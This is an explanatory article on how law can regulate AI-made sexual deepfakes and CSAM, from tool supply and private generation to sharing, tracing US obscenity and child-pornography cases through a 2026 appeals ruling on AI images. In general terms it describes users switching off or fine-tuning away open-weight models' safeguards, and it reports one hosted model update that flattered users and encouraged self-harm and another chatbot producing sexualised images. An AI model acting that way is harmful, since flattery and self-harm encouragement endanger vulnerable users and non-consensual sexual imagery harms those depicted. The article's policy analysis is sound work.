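# Should AI Rules Target Private Generation or Public Sharing?

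## At what points can the law act on AI-made material?

Generative AI systems produce images, text, audio and computer code from a user's instructions. They let a person working alone make in minutes what once took skill, time or other people's help, without having to show anyone the result. Some of that material, such as fake nude pictures of real people, sexual images of children, fraudulent messages and malicious code, does serious damage once it circulates. A government that wants to limit the damage can regulate private generation, which means making material with an AI system for oneself, or sharing, which ranges from sending a single message to publishing openly. It can also regulate the companies that supply the tools.

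Lawmakers faced a similar choice over the early internet. Jonathan Zittrain's 2003 article *Internet Points of Control* describes how the first attempts to regulate online pornography and pirated works targeted the source and the recipient, and to some extent the firms hosting the material. Attention then moved to the internet providers nearest the recipient. Pennsylvania allowed its attorney general to use court orders to make these providers block illegal sites. A point of control is a stage at which a rule applies, and AI-made material has five: supply of the tool, generation, possession, sharing and hosting.

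### One image, from tool to public post

In an invented case, Tom and Anna, both 19, are university classmates. Tom saves a photograph from Anna's social media page, uses an AI tool to turn it into a nude image, and keeps the file. A week later he sends it to his friend Ben, and the next day Tom sees that Ben has posted it on a public website. If Anna were 17, the image would count as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a felony-level matter in the United States, according to Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026). At 19, she is the subject of a sexual deepfake, which is a realistic fake intimate image of an identifiable person, made without that person's consent. In a similar real case in October 2023, according to the same source, boys at a New Jersey high school made explicit fakes of more than 30 classmates from ordinary social media photos.

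Before Tom does anything, someone has built the tool and someone else has made it available to him. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, sorted the technology behind such images into 11 categories, including training datasets, models, app stores, search engines, advertising, cloud hosting and payment processing. The maker of a nudification tool, software designed to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, knows what customers will do with it, while the maker of a general image model knows only that some customers will try to do the same. Even before there is a particular victim, a legislature could ban the tool, require safeguards in it, or make its maker pay for the damage. Few legislatures have done so. Of the 63 US state laws that Ding and colleagues read, 5 explicitly target technology companies, and most of the rest target individuals.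 Several state laws also forbid "creating" such images without making clear whether the creator is the person who typed the request or the company whose model generated the image.

Then Tom makes the image. A rule at this point would forbid making it, even if he never shared it. If he used a website, its operator received the photograph and the request, but if he ran the software on his own laptop, nobody else received them. Anna doesn't know about the image, and people disagree about whether Tom has already wronged her.

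The file is now on Tom's phone. Anyone who picks up the phone might find it, but Anna can't know it exists unless he tells her, and telling her could itself be a threat. The danger to her is mostly that Tom may later change his mind, lose the phone or fall out with her. The rule that fits this stage is a ban on possessing the image.

When Tom sends the picture to Ben, someone other than Tom knows about it for the first time. Ben can delete it, report it or pass it on. The messaging company carries the file but may be unable to look at it. The Decoder, reporting on a study of deepfakes in schools, describes images that circulated, sometimes for months, in private chat groups that platforms could not directly access. Bystanders were the first to report them. When Common Sense Media surveyed US teenagers who had shared AI-made sexual content, or knew someone who had, 55% said it was shared through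 disappearing social media posts, 48% through private group chats and 45% through one-to-one messages. An offence of sharing without consent would cover Tom at this point, and Ben as soon as he forwarded the picture.

Once Ben posts the image publicly, Anna, her family and any future employer can find out about it. Tom cannot take it back, though he never chose to publish it. The platform now hosts the image, so it can also find out and remove it. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act applies at this point by requiring covered platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report. Platforms can also catch repeat uploads with hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known illegal files.

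A rule that applies at the start of this chain could prevent everything that follows, but almost nobody is in a position to notice a breach. At later stages more people can notice, but the harm to Anna also grows, and she has already suffered by the time everybody can.

### Hosted services and local generation

How early anyone can notice the material depends largely on where the model runs. A hosted service runs on a company's computers, so the company receives every request. Local generation means running a model on one's own machine. It requires an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download, run and alter. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes the difference as one of control: the developer of a closed model mediates all use of it, but has no oversight of how people use an open one.

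The company behind a hosted service can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why most of these controls are lost once someone downloads a model. A developer can ship a filter with an open-weight model, but the user can switch it off. The user can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new examples) until it stops refusing, and the developer cannot recall it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026)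 adds that local use leaves no account or provider's log for an investigator to request.

Hosted services can still go unsupervised, though. In late December 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok, a hosted service, produced more than 6,700 sexualised images of women and girls an hour on the social network X, according to reports collected by Ding and colleagues. Most nudification websites are also hosted services, and their operators see every photograph that comes in but would have no business if they refused to process them. Hosting does give the law an operator to compel, and that operator relies on other companies. An audit of 85 nudification sites, cited by Ding and colleagues, found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of them. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the communities that make these images, accordingly recommends stricter rules for payment processors,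 model-hosting sites and file-sharing services.

Images generated locally are private, but the specialised models used to make them are often downloaded in the open. Hawkins and colleagues found about 35,000 publicly downloadable model variants built to depict identifiable people, with about 15 million downloads in total. In the sample they examined closely, 96% were of women. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) suggests that model-hosting sites could pick out suspicious uploads from their descriptions alone. Developers can also study abuse of comparable hosted models for clues to what people do with downloaded ones. Such indirect methods would not lead anyone to Tom. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), they reveal types of misuse but do not close the gap in visibility.

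How many Toms would go to the trouble of running a model at home? The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges that many users lack the skill or the incentive to strip safeguards from an open-weight model, and that the worry is the highly motivated few. That is some comfort to anyone who wants to regulate hosted services only. But Tom need not strip anything himself if somebody has already uploaded a version with the safeguards gone, and people on forums will show him how to use it. On 4chan, an anonymous message board, *It Takes a Forum* classed only 1.3% of posts as the work of such teachers, yet 56.3% of the users who later made images had dealt with one beforehand. (People who already mean to make images go looking for teachers, so the figure does not show that the teaching turned them into makers.)

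### What is new about generation

Faked nude photographs predate AI. PBS (2026) noted in a report on schools that people have been able to alter images for decades, and that AI has made it easy for anyone. That ease removes several conditions that older controls on production depended on.

The most obvious is the money and work each image takes. An illegal publisher in the age of print paid for every copy, and every picture faked by hand took somebody's time. Hawkins and colleagues found that about 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes are enough to adapt an open-weight model to one particular person. After that, making thousands of images takes little more effort than making one. The number of files on a seized computer used to be a rough guide to how seriously somebody was engaged in illegal production, but it becomes a poor one when a thousand images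 may take only an afternoon to make.

The maker also stops needing other people. Traditional production left a trail of suppliers, helpers and buyers, and police could start from any of them. Somebody did release the model Tom downloads, but once he has it he has no further dealings with a supplier, and if he only wants the pictures for himself he needs no distributor either. (If he relies on a nudification website, he depends on its operator every time.)

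Tom can also delete the images tonight and make similar ones tomorrow. This is a problem for any rule against possession, since he doesn't need to keep the images to have the use of them. The adaptation that Hawkins and colleagues describe is a small add-on file that contains no photograph of Anna but lets the model generate images of her at will. A statute that bans possession of the images but doesn't cover the add-on would leave him free to start again.

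### Possession offences and preventive offences

A possession offence is the crime of knowingly having something, whatever the person does with it. Assault and theft harm a victim when someone commits them, and the state punishes that harm. With possession, the harm often comes later or is done by someone else, and the state punishes the conduct because it makes later harm more likely. Crimes of this kind are called preventive offences, and critics call the trend towards them "pre-crime". The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Pre-crime and pre-punishment* lists possession with attempts, conspiracy and preparation as areas where criminal liability has been spreading, and warns against assigning guilt before any harm or wrongdoing.

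The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* distinguishes a harmful conduct principle from a harm prevention principle. Under the first, a legislature may criminalize conduct only if it is harmful or creates an unreasonable risk of harm. Under the second, the ban must be necessary to prevent harm and must not do disproportionate harm itself.

The harmful conduct principle and the harm prevention principle can lead to different conclusions about guns. A man who keeps a gun safely on his wall because he likes the look of it harms nobody, so the harmful conduct principle protects him. But if a general ban would save many lives that nothing else would save, the harm prevention principle allows the state to punish him along with the careless owners. He could easily have done without the gun, and an exemption for safe owners would encourage people who wrongly think themselves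 safe. With drugs, the harmful conduct principle can allow a ban that the harm prevention principle does not. Taking drugs may well be harmful, but a ban that hands the trade to gangs and frightens users away from doctors can do more damage than it prevents.

Tom's file raises both questions. Does keeping it hurt Anna? If not, would a ban on keeping such files stop enough of them from getting out to justify punishing people who would never have sent them? The second answer depends mainly on how often private images get out and whether a ban would deter anyone. A legislature can narrow the problem by punishing possession only with intent to share, but prosecutors would then have to prove what Tom intended. Some wrongs are also serious even if they cause no harm. The encyclopedia's example is a violation of an unconscious person that nobody ever discovers. Anyone who sees the secret deepfake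 the same way has a reason to forbid it that doesn't depend on preventing later harm.

### Three tests

The harm prevention principle requires strong evidence. It suggests three questions about a rule at any of the five points: whether the authorities can enforce it, how much enforcement would intrude on privacy, and how good the evidence is that the conduct does harm.

A rule is easier to enforce when breaches normally come to light, someone has the power to stop or punish them, and evasion takes real effort. It can work even if some people evade it, but not well if evasion is easy. For example, when the model-hosting site Civitai began removing models of real people, members of the communities described in *It Takes a Forum* moved to file-sharing services.

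A rule protects privacy better if it relies on information that a victim, a recipient or a company already has, as when Anna reports a public post, than if it works only when somebody inspects the devices or requests of large numbers of people whom nobody suspects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists gross invasions of privacy and selective enforcement among the reasons for leaving even a real wrong out of the criminal law. The two are connected, because if police refuse to search widely for a hidden offence, they will find it mainly on the phones of people they were searching for some other reason.

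Evidence of harm is the hardest of the three criteria to satisfy at the early points. A rule does well on this criterion if studies show that the conduct it forbids hurts people by itself, or measurably raises the chance that someone will be hurt later. A plausible account of how that might happen counts for much less. Existing surveys provide little evidence. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by the child-safety organisation Thorn, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20. Two per cent, or 24 people, said they had made a deepfake nude of somebody else. Education Week (2025) reported that 27% of this group had kept the images to themselves and more than half had shared them with friends or people at school. The best available figure for how often such images stay private therefore rests on six or seven young people who admitted making them. Surveying victims does not solve this problem.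 Six per cent of Thorn's respondents said that somebody had made such an image of them, but Thorn expects the true number to be higher because some victims do not know. Those who do know will often have found out because the image was shared, so surveys of victims overrepresent those cases.

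## Why may a person in the United States keep obscene material at home but not sell it?

American courts faced a version of the question about Tom's file long before AI, in cases about pornographic films and photographs. In half a dozen decisions between 1969 and 1973, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects people who keep obscene material at home, but that the government may punish them for selling it, mailing it, importing it, carrying it between states or showing it in a cinema. The Court later made an exception for sexual images of real children, which states may ban even in a private home.

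### What counts as obscene

In *Roth v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not cover obscenity. The Justices then could not agree on what obscenity was. For some years they overturned a conviction whenever at least five of them, each applying a separate test, thought the material was protected. They decided 31 cases this way.

The present definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973). A man advertising "adult" books by mass mailing had sent five brochures to a restaurant in Newport Beach, California. The manager and his mother opened the envelope and complained to the police. Under what lawyers now call the Miller test, material is obscene only if it meets all three of these conditions:

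1. An average person, judging by the standards of the community, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient (roughly, shameful or morbid) interest in sex.
2. It shows or describes sexual conduct, of a kind that state law specifically defines, in a patently offensive way.
3. As a whole, it has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

A jury may apply the standards of its own community on the first two points, so a film can be obscene in one town and lawful in another. Courts still use the test, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *Miller v. California*.

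Whether a picture is obscene does not depend on who appears in it or whether they agreed to be there. If Tom has wronged Anna, it is because the picture is of her, and that does not make it obscene. A plain nude may not be obscene at all, since the Supreme Court treats nudity alone as protected expression. The obscenity cases therefore govern only some of the sexual material that people make with AI. For the rest, the cases matter because of the Justices' reasons for treating keeping material differently from sharing it.

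### The films in Stanley's desk

The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), began as a gambling investigation. Federal and state agents had a warrant to search Stanley's house in Atlanta for evidence of illegal bookmaking. They found very little, but one of them found three reels of eight-millimetre film in an upstairs desk drawer. The agents watched the films on Stanley's projector for about 50 minutes, decided that the films were obscene and arrested him. A jury convicted him of knowingly possessing obscene matter, a felony that normally carried one to five years in prison.

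Stanley did not dispute that the films were obscene. Georgia therefore argued that, because the Constitution does not protect obscenity, a state can forbid people to have it, as it forbids them to have other things it considers harmful. The state gave three reasons for banning possession, and Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the Court, rejected all of them.

Georgia said it was protecting Stanley's own mind. Marshall replied that a state has no authority to pass laws to control a person's private thoughts. Georgia also said that obscene films might lead people to commit sexual crimes. Marshall saw little evidence of this, and wrote that, given what was then known, a state could no more ban the films for that reason than it could ban chemistry books because a reader might distil spirits at home. He added that among free people, the normal ways to prevent crime are education and punishing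 those who commit it. Georgia's third argument was that it needed the possession offence to enforce its ban on distribution, because intent to distribute is hard to prove. Marshall doubted that this difficulty existed and held that it would not justify the law even if it did.

The decision rests on two ideas, the privacy of the home and freedom of thought, which includes a right to receive information and ideas whatever their worth. Marshall combined them in the opinion's best-known sentence, which denies the government any business choosing the books and films of a man "sitting alone in his own house". Neither idea is enough by itself to explain what the right covers. Privacy of the home alone would also protect cocaine in a desk drawer, yet Marshall added in a footnote that governments could still punish people for possessing narcotics, firearms and stolen goods. If the right rested only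 on freedom of thought, Stanley could also have carried his films through an airport, but it does not extend that far.

Marshall expressed no view on bans on possessing other kinds of printed or filmed material, for which he said a state might have compelling reasons. His example was documents that the possessor has reason to believe could be used to injure the United States. No one asked the Court about making obscene material for oneself. Georgia's statute punished manufacture only when the maker intended to sell, show or circulate the result. Three of the nine Justices would have freed Stanley because the warrant covered gambling records and not films, without deciding whether the Constitution protects possession of obscenity. One of them, Byron White, wrote the main opinions that limited *Stanley* two years later.

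### Why the right to keep did not become a right to get

A right to keep films is of little use if nobody may lawfully supply them, and defendants soon argued that the right must extend further. Norman Reidel had advertised a one-dollar illustrated booklet about imported pornography to readers over 21, and mailed a copy to a postal inspector who answered the advertisement. The trial judge dismissed the charges, reasoning that if people have a right to receive such material, someone must have a right to deliver it.

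The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Reidel* (1971) reversed that ruling. Justice White explained that Stanley's right came from his freedom of mind and the privacy of his home, not from any protection for the films themselves. A seller therefore could not claim a right to sell them. Reidel wanted to do business through the mail and was not complaining that the government had intruded on his private thoughts.

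Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed, and came closer to explaining the right's purpose. He thought *Reidel* left intact a protective zone around a person's inner life, "be it rich or sordid", which the government could not enter merely because it disapproved of obscenity. The government could close the channels of distribution without entering that zone. This reasoning is coherent, but it gives limited protection to a person who may keep the obscene material he already has but may have no legal way to get more.

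On the same day, the Court decided *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971). Customs officers had seized the photographs from the luggage of Milton Luros, who was returning from Europe and meant to use at least some of them in an illustrated edition of the *Kama Sutra*. White wrote that a port of entry is not a traveller's home, so officers could take obscene pictures even from someone who wanted them only for himself. Just three other Justices joined that part of the opinion. Justice Potter Stewart accepted that the government could stop commercial imports. But if customs officers could take a single book that a tourist was bringing home to read, he wrote, he did not understand what *Stanley* meant.

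Marshall, who wrote the *Stanley* opinion, thought it "disingenuous" to say that the decision had depended on where the search took place. For him, the test was whether the material threatened anyone the state could properly protect, and photographs in a suitcase threatened neither children nor unwilling adults. He thought the government could act if Luros published them.

Justice Hugo Black, joined by William Douglas, argued in dissent that the power to search could not distinguish luggage from homes, because police search both. Black suggested that *Stanley* might end up protecting only someone who wrote "salacious books" in the attic, printed them in the basement and sat down to read them in the living room.

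Black meant this as ridicule, but it closely describes local generation. Tom types a request, his laptop makes the picture, and he looks at it there. Nobody sends him the image or carries it across a border, so he needs none of the rights that the Court refused to Reidel and Luros. He has to get the model from somewhere, as Black's author had to get a printing press, but a model is a tool, not an obscene picture. A hosted service fits less well because the company delivers the picture to a customer, which looks more like Reidel's trade.

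In 1973, alongside *Miller*, a majority of the Supreme Court held that *Stanley* gave people no right to import obscene material for private use, a position only four Justices had supported in 1971. Customs officials at Los Angeles airport had stopped a man named Paladini with pornographic material from Mexico that he wanted purely for private use, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Twelve 200-Ft. Reels of Film*. The Court said Congress was free to create an exemption for private use.

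In *United States v. Orito* (1973), prosecutors charged Orito with taking some 83 reels of film by airline from San Francisco to Milwaukee, including as many as eight to ten copies of some of them. A lower court threw out the charge because it held that the Constitution protected "non-public transportation" of obscene material. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Congress could keep obscene material out of the stream of commerce even when a person carries it privately and intends it for private use.

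In *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton*, the Supreme Court considered whether an Atlanta theatre could show obscene films to willing adults. Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism* describes a sign at the theatre that required proof of being 21 and asked anyone offended by nudity to stay out. The sign addressed both dangers that Marshall had cited in *Stanley* to justify controlling distribution: that obscene material would reach children, and that it would intrude on people who did not want to see it. The Court still ruled against the theatre, holding that there was no First Amendment right to show obscene films even to consenting adults, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case. Annenberg Classroom, a civics education site, lists quality of life and public safety among the state interests that the Court relied on.

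By the end of 1973, the right depended on both of the ideas in *Stanley* together. It protected what people read or watched, but only in their own homes. The theatre case also shows that the legal line does not follow harm very closely. A man could lawfully watch a film alone at home, but the state could punish showing the same film to an audience of strangers who had all bought tickets and chosen to be there. The Court let legislatures restrict commercial obscenity based on a general judgement about it, and demanded much stronger reasons only when they regulated what people kept at home.

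### Images of real children

When it considered sexual images of children, the Court shifted its focus from the viewer to the child in the picture. Paul Ferber, who owned a bookshop in Manhattan, sold an undercover police officer two sexual films of young boys. A jury acquitted him of the charges that required the films to be obscene, but convicted him under a New York law that did not require obscenity.

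The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that law in *New York v. Ferber* (1982). White wrote for the Court that Miller was the wrong test because whether a film appeals to an average viewer's interest in sex has no connection with whether someone hurt a child to make it. Serious artistic value makes no difference to the child either. Making the films required sexually exploiting a child, and circulating them made the injury worse because the child had to grow up knowing that other people were watching a permanent record of it. Sales also gave producers a reason to make more. Producers worked in secret but needed a visible network to sell their films, so the most practical way to stop them might be to "dry up the market" by punishing sellers and advertisers.

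These reasons limited the decision to visual records of real children. The Court said that depictions that did not involve a live performance remained protected unless they were obscene. It suggested that a serious film or play that needed such a scene could use a young-looking adult or simulation.

*Ferber* was about distribution. Eight years later, *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) was a harder case for anyone who relied on *Stanley*, because it concerned private possession. Police with a valid warrant had found four sexually explicit photographs of naked adolescent boys in Clyde Osborne's home in Columbus, Ohio, and a court sentenced him to six months in prison for possessing them. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that a state could make this a crime. Justice White wrote that Georgia had been trying to protect Stanley's mind from his films, whereas Ohio was trying to protect the children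 in the photographs.

The main reason was the market. If people who want such pictures risk prison for having them, fewer will buy them, and producers will have less reason to abuse children. Ohio said that much of the trade had gone underground since *Ferber*, so that attacking producers and distributors alone no longer worked. Nineteen states had already banned possession. The Court added that a ban encourages owners to destroy pictures that would otherwise go on haunting the victims, and that abusers use such pictures to persuade other children to take part in sex. (Osborne nevertheless won a new trial, because the judge had not told the jury that it must find the nudity lewd.)

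In *Osborne*, the Court thus accepted an argument similar to the enforcement argument that had failed in *Stanley*, because the interest behind it was stronger. The evidence that possession bans reduce production was little more than a plausible inference. The Court called it reasonable for Ohio to conclude that demand would fall, without asking for proof that it had fallen anywhere. *Child Pornography and the Right to Privacy*, an article on the decision, describes the Court as balancing the harm to the child against the effectiveness of a possession ban in curbing production. On that reading, the ban is justified only to the extent that it reduces production. This reasoning also assumes that the owner got the pictures from somebody else, but a person who generates an image alone, without paying anyone, gives no producer a reason to abuse a child.

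### Images of children who do not exist

In 1996 Congress passed the Child Pornography Prevention Act, which extended the federal ban to virtual CSAM, meaning computer-made sexual imagery of children that depicts no actual child. The Act also covered sexual imagery of adults who looked like minors, and it applied whether or not the material was obscene. An adult-video trade association challenged the Act, and the Supreme Court struck down these parts of it in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for five Justices, and Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result.

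One problem was the law's breadth. Education Week (2002) reported that Kennedy named *Traffic*, *American Beauty* and a 1996 *Romeo and Juliet* among films whose themes the law covered. A more basic problem was that *Ferber* did not support the law. Virtual CSAM records no abuse, so circulating it does not repeat an injury to any child, and the Court in *Ferber* had recommended simulation as a lawful alternative. That left the government with four arguments about indirect harm.

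The government argued that abusers might show the images to children to draw them into sex. The Court answered that the government can punish adults who do this without taking the images away from all other adults. The government also argued that abusers who viewed the images might "whet their own sexual appetites", a phrase of Congress's quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia, and go on to harm real children. Kennedy answered much as Marshall had answered Georgia, that a tendency to encourage crime is not enough to justify a ban on speech. The Court did not have to decide how strong that tendency was.

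The government drew its third argument from *Osborne*. It said that virtual and real images circulate in the same market, so tolerating virtual images sustains the trade in real ones. The Court thought the opposite more likely, because if buyers could not tell the two apart, producers could switch to virtual images and avoid prison. Finally, the government feared that defendants with photographs of real abuse would claim that a computer had made them. The Court refused to let the government ban lawful speech to make unlawful speech easier to prosecute.

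This last argument depends most on the state of technology, and convincing fakes are far easier to make now than in 2002. Thomas agreed that the ban was too sweeping but left open the possibility of regulating some virtual images in the future, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *High court strikes down ‘virtual’ child porn ban*. Liu, in a law journal article, objects to the decision on broader grounds, arguing that preventing indirect harm to children is a compelling interest in its own right.

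After the ruling, prosecutors could still use obscenity law against anyone who distributed obscene virtual CSAM. But according to Law.co, a federal district court held in *United States v. Anderegg* that *Stanley* protects keeping it at home.

Another section of the 1996 Act banned using a computer to turn innocent pictures of real children into sexual ones, for example by grafting a child's school photograph onto a naked body. The challengers did not contest that section, so the Court did not rule on it and it stayed in force, as the Lawrence Journal-World reported. If Anna were 17, Tom's picture would be much closer to these altered photographs than to virtual CSAM. Nobody abused her to make it, so *Ferber*'s concern about production does not apply, but she is a real person whom its circulation would hurt. *Ferber* and *Osborne* do not settle whether that is reason enough to punish Tom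 while the picture is only on his phone.

The decisions leave the government with these powers:

| Material | May it punish keeping the material at home? | May it punish selling, sending, importing or exhibiting it? |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene material showing adults | No (*Stanley*) | Yes (*Reidel* and the 1973 cases) |
| Sexual images made with real children | Yes (*Osborne*) | Yes (*Ferber*) |
| Innocent photographs of real children altered into sexual images | Not decided in these cases; federal ban left in force | Not decided in these cases; federal ban left in force |
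| Virtual CSAM that is obscene | Disputed (*Anderegg*) | Yes, under obscenity law |
| Virtual CSAM that is not obscene | No (*Free Speech Coalition*) | No (*Free Speech Coalition*) |

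## Does a right to keep images at home cover generating them with AI?

On 25 August 2026, in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit ruled that the Constitution protects a Wisconsin man's right to keep obscene AI-made images of imaginary children on his laptop at home. Prosecutors may still try him for producing such images on the same laptop. The ruling therefore leaves open whether people have a right to generate these images privately, and it applies only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, where the court hears appeals. That open question matters more than the one about possession, because anyone who generates an image locally has to produce it before he can possess it.

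### What prosecutors say Anderegg did

Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, installed Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, on his personal laptop and added components that other users had built to make it better at depicting genitals. They say he then typed detailed prompts and used "negative" prompts, which specify what a model should leave out, to exclude adults. According to the Justice Department's *Government's Brief in Support of Detention* (2024), the laptop held over 13,000 generated images, of which hundreds, and perhaps thousands, were sexual images of young children.

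Since he ran the model himself, no company saw his requests. Investigators allege that he told a 15-year-old boy on Instagram how he made such pictures and sent him some. They learned of him when Instagram's parent company, Meta, reported the messages. None of this had been proven when the appeal was heard. The judges assumed it was true, as they do when the only issue is whether a charge can go ahead.

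The government concedes that the images it charged him over show no actual child and that it cannot link them to one. *Osborne* lets states punish people for keeping sexual images of real children, so it did not directly apply. Prosecutors instead used section 1466A of the federal criminal code, which Congress passed in 2003 in response to *Free Speech Coalition*. It covers drawings, cartoons and computer-made images, even if the child does not exist, but the provisions prosecutors used here apply only to obscene images. The Justice Department's *Sealed Indictment* (2024) contains three counts under section 1466A and one, Count 3, under a separate law against sending obscene matter to children under 16.

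| Count | Alleged crime | Alleged dates | Status after the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Producing obscene images of minors | 20 October to 28 December 2023 | Stands |
| 2 | Distributing them | 7 October 2023 | Stands |
| 3 | Sending obscene matter to a child under 16 | 7 October 2023 | Stands |
| 4 | Possessing obscene images of minors | 20 October 2023 to 22 February 2024 | Dismissed |

Anderegg allegedly sent the pictures to the boy on 7 October, but the period covered by Count 1, the production charge, begins 13 days later. So to convict him on that count, the government does not have to prove that anybody else saw the images he made.

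Anderegg asked the trial judge, James Peterson, to dismiss the production and possession charges. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Anderegg*, a summary for law students, he claimed a right to produce obscene material privately in his home as well as to possess it there. In February 2025 Peterson dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. The government appealed the dismissal, so the appeals court considered only the possession charge.

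### Why the possession charge failed

Judge Lee, writing for all three judges, asked whether *Stanley* covered Anderegg's situation. If it did, he had to decide whether the reasons that allowed Ohio to ban home possession of real CSAM also applied to images of children who do not exist. Law.co reproduces his opinion in full.

The government first tried to distinguish *Stanley* by pointing to Section 1466A's requirement of a connection to interstate commerce. Prosecutors planned to prove that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. They argued that the charge therefore concerned more than possession at home. Lee replied that Congress has no general power to punish crimes, so federal criminal laws usually include such a requirement to bring the conduct within Congress's authority. The requirement has little to do with why the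 conduct is wrong. The films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government had also conceded at oral argument that, on this count, it would rely only on Anderegg's having the images in his home. If the commerce argument had succeeded, *Stanley* would have offered little protection in federal cases, because almost every laptop has crossed a state or national border.

The government also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material showing adults. It cited *United States v. Williams* (2008), in which the Supreme Court wrote that the government may not criminalize mere possession of obscene material "involving adults". Lee thought the phrase only reflected the usual contrast between obscenity and CSAM. He wrote that *Stanley* depended on where the films were, not what they showed. This slightly oversimplifies *Stanley*, because Marshall's opinion left room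 for bans on some other materials if the state had compelling reasons. Lee considered those reasons next.

He found that the Supreme Court had already rejected every reason the government offered, in *Free Speech Coalition*.

One of the government's concerns was grooming. Lee accepted that abusers use images to draw children into sex, and thought realistic AI images might be more dangerous than the cartoons and video games of 2002, but the earlier ruling bound him. The allegations against Anderegg illustrate both sides of the argument. He is accused of sending sexual pictures to a 15-year-old, which is what the government fears, but Counts 2 and 3 already cover that conduct.

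The government also argued that looking at such images makes sex with children seem normal to viewers. In 2002 the Supreme Court had asked for a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, which left the government free to return with better evidence. Lee compared the government's briefs in the two cases and found that the later one repeated the same claims without new support. He also looked at some of the research and called the results inconclusive. New studies could revive this argument more easily than any of the government's others.

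Prosecutors also argued that a ban on possessing virtual images would shrink the trade in real ones. Lee gave the same answer the Supreme Court gave in 2002.

The prosecutors' remaining argument was that generated images are hard to tell from real photographs. They repeated the old concern that people with real photographs could use this as a defence, and added that investigators would waste time searching for children who do not exist. Lee admitted to "some misgivings" on this point but thought the argument identical to one the Supreme Court had rejected. A lower court must follow the Supreme Court even when technology has changed.

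His reasoning is weak in one place, because the ban in *Free Speech Coalition* covered images that were not obscene. Anderegg's images are assumed to be obscene, and he would have no right to sell or send them, so the government can fairly say that the 2002 decision protected different material. Lee answers that *Stanley* makes it lawful to keep obscene images at home even though the images themselves are unprotected, as the Supreme Court explained in *Reidel*. This is a sound reading of *Reidel*, but another court could easily refuse to combine the two precedents.

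### Other courts, and the judges' own doubts

Some courts treat the question as settled once an image is found obscene. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the defendant argued that section 1466A could not apply to his anime images because they did not depict real children. The judges replied that the law covers only obscene images, which the First Amendment does not protect whether the children are real or fictional. Seaton's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter (2026), asked the Supreme Court in March 2026 to take the case. Their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* describes it as a conviction over a hand-drawn cartoon on his computer. The part of the law they quote forbids possession with intent to distribute, and *Stanley* has never protected anyone who plans to pass the material on. *Seaton* is therefore easier to reconcile with *Anderegg* than it first appears.

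*United States v. Handley* (2008) is also less like *Anderegg* than it looks, because it involved imports, which *Stanley* does not protect. Christopher Handley, a collector in Iowa, had ordered Japanese comics that arrived by international mail. A federal judge struck down parts of section 1466A that did not require an image to meet the full obscenity test, but let the obscenity charges go ahead, and Handley later pleaded guilty.

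The Ohio case of Cody Prater conflicts more directly with the Seventh Circuit's ruling. According to the Justice Department's February 2026 press release, *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses*, a jury convicted him of receiving and possessing obscene AI-made images of child abuse, along with videos of real abuse. Prater had made the AI images from his own text prompts. Before the trial, the judge had ruled that the First Amendment protects neither possession nor receipt of such material. Ohio is outside the Seventh Circuit, so both rulings can stand, and whether someone has a right to keep these images at home may depend on the state they live in.

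Lee was uneasy about his own result. In a separate concurrence, which Judge Kolar joined, he asked for guidance from the Supreme Court "if an appropriate case should arise". He recalled that in 2002 Justice Clarence Thomas had written that if technology ever made it impossible to prove that images showed real children, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating a narrow category of lawful images. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had expected this to happen soon. Lee wrote that, according to some experts, it may have happened. He cited testimony from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of CSAM, that AI images are adding to the work of police. He also cited a warning that offenders can disguise photographs of real abuse to look computer-made.

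Lee also raised an argument that the government had not made. Researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image models. If developers want such images for training, Lee suggested, the market for AI-made images might increase demand for real ones, which would raise the concerns behind *Osborne* again. He said the record contained too little evidence to evaluate these questions, which may make *Anderegg* a poor case for the Supreme Court to decide them in.

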